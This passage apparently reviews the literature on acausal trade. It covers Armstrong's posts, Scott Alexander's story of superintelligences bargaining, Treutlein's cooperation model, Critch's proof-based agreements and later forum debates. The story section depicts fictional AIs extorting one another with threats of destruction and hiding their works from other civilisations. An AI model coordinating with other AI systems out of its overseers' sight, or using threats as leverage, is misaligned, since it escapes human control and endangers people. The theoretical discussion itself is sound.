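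Armstrong proposed dealing with this by changing what the agent values. It could value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly obeys the known laws of physics, will last for trillions of years and limits how fast information can travel. A simulation detailed enough to meet this description would be indistinguishable from the real world, and Armstrong thought the people in it would matter morally just as much.

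The simplest version of this change would make the agent incompetent in strange worlds. If its utility were constant wherever the laws of physics failed, nothing it did in such a world would affect its utility, so it would always act as if the laws held. Even if the voice of God boomed from every electron, it would assume it had witnessed an unlikely quantum fluke. To avoid this, Armstrong multiplied the utility function U by a realism factor r(w), which is close to 1 for a plausible world w and much lower for a miraculous or clearly simulated one.

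Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a simulation, and r is 0.001 for simulated worlds and 1 for the real one. In its decisions, the simulated worlds have a weight of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the real world has a weight of 0.1. The agent therefore acts as if it were about 99% sure of being in the real world, and simulators have little influence over it. If it later gets overwhelming evidence that it is in a simulation, only simulated worlds remain, and the factor of 0.001 no longer affects its choices because it applies to all of them equally. The agent can then act sensibly again.

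The drawback is that the agent acts wrongly if it is in a simulation and hasn't yet found out. In the example, it ignores a possibility that it considers 90% likely. Armstrong accepted that any solution must have a drawback like this, because the designer is deliberately making the agent act as though it were not simulated. The designer must also prevent the agent from changing r(w) through its own actions, and make sure that ordinary events don't greatly alter the balance between realistic and simulated worlds. Armstrong also suggested capping U, so that a tiny chance of an enormous reward in a miraculous world can't dominate the agent's decisions.

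### Superintelligences that might meet

The only detailed illustration of acausal trade that Armstrong knew was Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which Alexander reposted in 2017, about five years after writing it. In the story, an AI named 9-tsiak wakes up billions of years ago near the centre of a galaxy. It reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that an older one would be strong enough to destroy it. So it simulates the oldest superintelligence, called Older Brother, and tries to negotiate a surrender by threatening to ruin a region of space if it is attacked.

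Older Brother replies that it is frightened too. When it woke up, it also thought it was probably not the first, and began negotiating its own surrender. The two agree that whichever AI turns out to be stronger will protect the weaker one's values, so each gives up a little and no longer risks losing everything. They might merge their values or leave the weaker AI in control of its own star system.

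Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare any biological civilisation that might one day build a superintelligence. 9-tsiak refuses, arguing that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother answers that, if it does exist, it will destroy any AI that has not made this promise. 9-tsiak gives in and also agrees to hide its engineering works from young civilisations. In the final scene, set in 2114, an AI built on Earth hints to a puzzled human that this is why no aliens colonised the planet.

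Armstrong concluded that the deal is not strictly acausal, because 9-tsiak expects that it may meet an older AI and uses the simulation to predict how that meeting would go. He described the result as a network of AIs that agree not to interfere with one another or with AIs that don't exist yet, a weaker form of the pre-existence deal. The result also resembles his exception for networks that enforce their rules, because 9-tsiak accepts the final demand only under threat of destruction.

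Armstrong returned to the distinction in *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019), a short post in which he uses "fully" only for agents whose futures never interact. He wrote that his barrier works against a copy in another universe but fails against a copy in the next room that the agent will meet after both have chosen. A partner who later meets the agent can find out whether anyone ever switched the agent on and treat it accordingly.

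Readers of the story doubted that the AIs would accept these terms. One noted that the bargain assumes diminishing returns. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would prefer a 50.001% chance of filling the whole universe with them to the certainty of filling half. Another thought that an AI should make peace with existing rivals but conquer civilisations that had not yet built one, since an AI that never exists can't take revenge. Enforcing the rule would also be dangerous, because an AI that had been conquering such civilisations might by then be stronger than the enforcers. These objections matter less if the network is already large and powerful, but the story doesn't explain how it would reach that point.

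Armstrong concluded that, apart from pre-existence deals and infinite universes, most of the difficulties were practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems when he began the series. Agents have to divide the gains and avoid extortion. They may be too unusual for anyone to predict, they may hold incompatible values or ideas of fairness, or their designers may have given them trade barriers. Each of these problems makes the network smaller, and the double decrease compounds the loss, so trade could disappear altogether.

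Armstrong also considered the opposite possibility, that the number of potential agents is so absurdly high that a lot of trade happens anyway. In his model, if each possible partner has a one in a million chance of existing, an agent needs a trillion of them to expect the same gain as from one partner who is certain to exist. He thought a vast number was probably necessary to make up for the guesswork, since "all the other agents exist only in our heads" and anyone estimating how many there are could easily be biased or mistaken.

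## How later work tested the series, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Treutlein built a more general model of acausal cooperation than Armstrong's and used it to check the double decrease, revising the work in 2023. The work is about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that cooperating is evidence that similar agents elsewhere in a large universe cooperate too. Caspar Oesterheld set out this idea in a 2017 paper.

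ECL relies on similarity between agents, so they don't need to simulate each other. Oesterheld drew practical conclusions from this. For example, people who campaign for their own moral values should expect similar people elsewhere to campaign for different ones, so the efforts may cancel out. Treutlein regards ECL as a special case of acausal trade that humans might be able to carry out, whereas trade between agents that simulate each other is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

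### What an agent can expect from strangers

Treutlein's model has n agents in separate universes and sorts them into types by their values and circumstances. An agent of type t has the expected utility

EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′→t)

where u(t′→t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for an agent of type t, and p(t′|t) is the probability that type t assigns to any given stranger being of type t′. The sum covers every type, including t.

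The first term is what the agent does for itself, and it hardly matters when n is very large. An agent could give away everything it has and barely notice the loss. Compromising still has a price, because the other agents of type t compromise too and produce less of what type t wants. A deal therefore benefits type t only if

Σ p(t′|t) × (what each agent of type t′ adds) ≥ p(t|t) × (what each agent of type t gives up)

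where the sum now covers only the other types. An agent that is certain everyone shares its values has nothing to gain. Doubts about whether strangers reason similarly enough to cooperate enter the formula in the same way as doubts about their values, which fits Armstrong's view that all such problems weaken trade.

The model assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe. This excludes agents that care about averages or have diminishing returns across the whole universe. Armstrong had found that trade with such agents was harder.

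### How fast the gains fall

Treutlein then took two types of agent with equal resources and asked how much they would gain as each came to think the other less common. Let b be the probability an agent assigns to a given stranger being of the other type. At b = 1/2, everyone thinks the types are equally common, while at b = 1/10, each type thinks nine in ten strangers share its values.

The answer depends on how quickly returns diminish. Armstrong's cost curve gives square-root returns. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. Treutlein took the logarithmic case from Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" (2019), in which reaching a deal at all matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it. Treutlein's formulas give the following gains, as percentages of what an agent would expect without trade.

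| Belief in the other type (b) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gain for small b is about half the square of b/(1 − b), which matches the double decrease Armstrong described. But with logarithmic returns and a billion units, the gain falls almost in proportion to b.

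The reason is how much utility each partner provides. At b = 1/10, agents with square-root returns spend only 1.2% of their resources on the other type, which gives that type 11% of the utility it would get from all those resources. Partners are rarer, and each provides much less utility than at b = 1/2. Agents with logarithmic returns spend 10% of their resources, and 100 million units still provide 89% of the utility of the full billion. Partners are just as rare, but each provides nearly as much utility as at b = 1/2.

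Gains also depend on whether the types agree about how common each type is. In another of Treutlein's examples with square-root returns, everyone believes that three quarters of agents are type 1 and a quarter are type 2. Type 1 then gains about 23% and type 2 about 56%. When each type instead believes that the other makes up a quarter, both gain only 5.4%. Type 1 has the same belief about type 2's share in both cases, but in the first case type 2 also expects most strangers to be type 1 and gives accordingly. A rare type can therefore do well from trade if everyone knows how rare it is.

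### Which deal, and with whom

Armstrong took the units of utility as given and set bargaining aside. Treutlein uses Armstrong's cost curve in an example that shows the problem this leaves. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for each unit that either of them spends on her values, while Bob gets √(2x) from each person who spends x on his. If both serve only themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each spends 2 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4. If each spends only 1.5 units on Bob's values, she gets 12 and he gets about 3.46. Both people do better under either deal than under no deal, but Alice prefers the second deal and Bob prefers the first.

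Oesterheld had suggested rescaling everyone's utility functions to a common measure and maximising the total. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had stayed out. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. This gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. Measuring Bob's utility in units half as large would double every product and leave the choice unchanged, so nobody has to compare Alice's utility with Bob's.

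The Nash solution is also simple enough that strangers might arrive at it independently, though Treutlein does not show that they would. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as acting alone can be an equilibrium among agents who treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices. Many deals meet this condition, so the agents need some other reason to expect the same one.

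They also need to agree on the disagreement point. An obvious choice is the outcome in which every agent pursues only its own values, but an agent might get better terms by committing to harm the others if they reach no deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get 3 each by acting alone. With threats, the disagreement point is worth −3 to one player and 2 to the other. The Nash solution adds 5.5 and 2.75 respectively, so the first player ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get without bargaining. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL, where nobody can make one explicitly, but leaves the question open.

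A deal that looks fair may also fail because some members would do better without the rest. Armstrong wondered in *Acausal Trade* whether agents would join several networks or almost always just one. In one of Treutlein's three-agent examples, each agent gets 3 without trade, and the Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third agent receives the most although it has little to offer. The other two can get 5 each by trading only with each other, so they have a reason to leave.

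Such a split can hurt the agent left behind. In another example, the three agents get 5, 5 and 15 without trade, because the third also values what the other two make for themselves. When those two switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third drops to 5. Treutlein proves that the model always has at least one deal that no group would want to leave, but in this example every such deal makes the third agent worse off than if nobody had traded.

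### When the agents will meet

In December 2019, Armstrong limited the claim for his trade barrier to "fully" acausal trade, between agents that will never meet.

Daniel Kokotajlo commented that he would rather keep the usual name for that case and call trade between agents that later meet "pre-causal acausal trade", because both are the same phenomenon in different circumstances. The agents do reason the same way in both cases, but a designer who wants to prevent trade still has to know which case applies, since the barrier stops only one of them.

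### Proofs instead of simulations

In many accounts of acausal trade, the partners simulate each other. Each partner's simulation of the other must then contain a simulation of the first partner, which contains another of the second, and so on. In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) criticises an account by Scott Alexander in which civilisations in separate universes simulate each other and come to share a moral law. Heinen argues that such trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect.

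Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, also rejects the usual story about nested simulations, but thinks agents can reach agreements with less computation by writing proofs about each other. One method uses Payor's lemma, a result in logic. Let x be the statement that both agents cooperate, and suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove the sentence "if x is provable, then x is true". If x were provable, both agents could easily prove this sentence too, so both would cooperate and x would be true. This argument proves the sentence, and both agents can find it, so they both cooperate without either running a copy of the other.

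The method assumes that each agent knows the other's rule. Proofs may save computing time, though one commenter doubted even that because searching for proofs is intractable. An agent also can't use proofs to identify its partners. Critch proposes that a civilisation stop looking for individual partners and instead produce what civilisations in general would value, so that many of them reward it at once. It can also help settle shared norms, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch expects many of these norms to concern respect for boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their homes.

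Critch does not discuss Armstrong's series, but the 2017 model shows how much a single effort that serves many partners could help. With separate gifts, the expected gain from a hundred candidates is only 0.5 if each has a one in ten chance of existing. If a single effort serves all of them equally well, the expected gain is 50, the same as with ten partners who certainly exist, so the agent no longer loses anything by not knowing which candidates are real.

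Critch's proposal does without simulations, but a civilisation still has to know what most others want. One commenter imagined that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason nobody on Earth could guess. Agents with unusual values would also gain little, since they would help produce popular goods while few others produced what they wanted. Another reader asked whether the proposal was the same as ECL, which also does not need simulations. The two overlap, but ECL needs agents that resemble each other, while Critch hopes that quite different civilisations would reason their way to the same norms.

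### Paying partners that do not exist

Armstrong had argued that a pre-existence deal is insurance that always comes too late. Others have since defended trade with agents that turn out not to exist, without addressing his posts. Their main example supposes that AI systems destroy most of the civilisations that build them. Each surviving civilisation could set aside a millionth of its resources to pay such AIs elsewhere to spare their makers. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the AIs demand a thousand times more than they give up, the payments could buy the other civilisations about a trillionth of the resources in their own worlds.

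An AI considering this bargain may find that the civilisation offering it was never going to survive anywhere. Defenders say the AI should sometimes accept anyway. A partner with a one in ten chance of existing has to offer more than ten times what it asks for, and it may do so if it badly wants insurance. Considering such partners also gives an agent more offers to choose from. Critics reply that similar civilisations may all fail for the same reason, leaving nobody to honour the bargain, and that other traders may offer more than the survivors do.

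The defence works only for an agent that judges the bargain by the odds before it learns the outcome. In one version, the agent studies a civilisation's physical history but doesn't work out whether that history leads to survival, much as it might leave a digit of π uncalculated. Armstrong had used the example of 17 × 19 to argue that an agent should do the calculation first. The defence explains why an agent might want to have made such a deal, but it gives an agent that already knows the answer no reason to ignore that answer.

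The disagreement continued in posts about trade between universes. In *Universes can specialize*, Stein-Perlman (2026) allows for deals that look good from behind a veil of ignorance and that agents keep after the veil lifts. A commenter on Ebtekar's *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* (2025) called it "nonstandard" to satisfy the preferences of something nonexistent in return for a nonexistent reward.

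### Whether anyone can model a distant partner

Ebtekar doubted that acausal trade made sense in practice, partly because natural selection does not favour agents that spend resources on other universes. Another reason was that nobody has an objective way to assign probabilities to all the universes that mathematics allows. Ebtekar agreed that both objections are much weaker when the probabilities come from the physics of our own universe.

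A commenter objected, more basically, that there are too many possible agents to model individually. Spending even one atom for one femtosecond on any particular agent would be far too much. An agent could only consider an average over an enormous class, and the preferences in that class would almost cancel out. The commenter thought trade might be conceivable if there were no more than about 10^30 plausible sets of preferences, and considered even that very unlikely.

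Nobody in this exchange cited Armstrong, but his model supports part of the objection, because in it an agent gains far less from many improbable partners than from a few certain ones.

Another commenter replied that an agent can narrow the search by considering only universes with similar physics, and only agents that would settle for something close to their ideal. A partner that wants a very precise molecular structure might accept plain granite spheres, which would also satisfy many others. The sceptic answered that finding one such partner is not enough, because the agent has to average over all of them. The reply succeeds only if a few products satisfy a large share of possible agents. Treutlein lists a version of this as an open problem, asking whether values fall into a fairly small number of clusters or there are as many types as agents.

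Some participants expected simulations to supply the missing information. Stein-Perlman proposes that an advanced civilisation simulate other universes, learn what their inhabitants value, and produce whatever its own universe is best suited to making. The gain from this specialisation does not require diminishing returns. In the game of Clippy and Stapley, each agent can make either 10 of the item the other values or 1 of the item it values itself. If the partner exists with probability q, cooperating gains 10q − 1 more than defecting. This difference falls linearly as q falls and reaches zero at q = 0.1. Above that probability, neither agent has any reason to give less.

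A commenter objected that what other universes produce is fixed, so an agent only loses by giving. Stein-Perlman answered by comparing the situation to Newcomb's problem. This repeated the old dispute over causal decision theory. Stein-Perlman did not try to settle it and said that readers could take the whole post as conditional on acausal cooperation working.

In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a short post online by May 2026, Tom Davidson argues that traders need not run all the simulations themselves. A simulation of Earth made for entertainment or social science would also reveal who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Its makers could sell this information to traders in their own universe. Someone pointed out in reply that simulations made for entertainment might favour entertaining outcomes, which would make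 them a poor guide to what usually happens.

Another reply raised the problem of free-riding. There are too many civilisations to simulate, so traders would have to study a sample and base their gifts on the results. A civilisation outside the sample could then collect gifts and give nothing, and if enough civilisations did this, trade might break down. Davidson answered that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Civilisations could then reward only those they had seen rewarding others, although Davidson was unsure whether they could reach that arrangement.

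The arithmetic works only if the simulated civilisations match real ones. Without data about a distant civilisation, a simulator can produce a plausible history much more easily than the real one. Rewarding an invented civilisation gives a real one little reason to cooperate unless the two are very alike.
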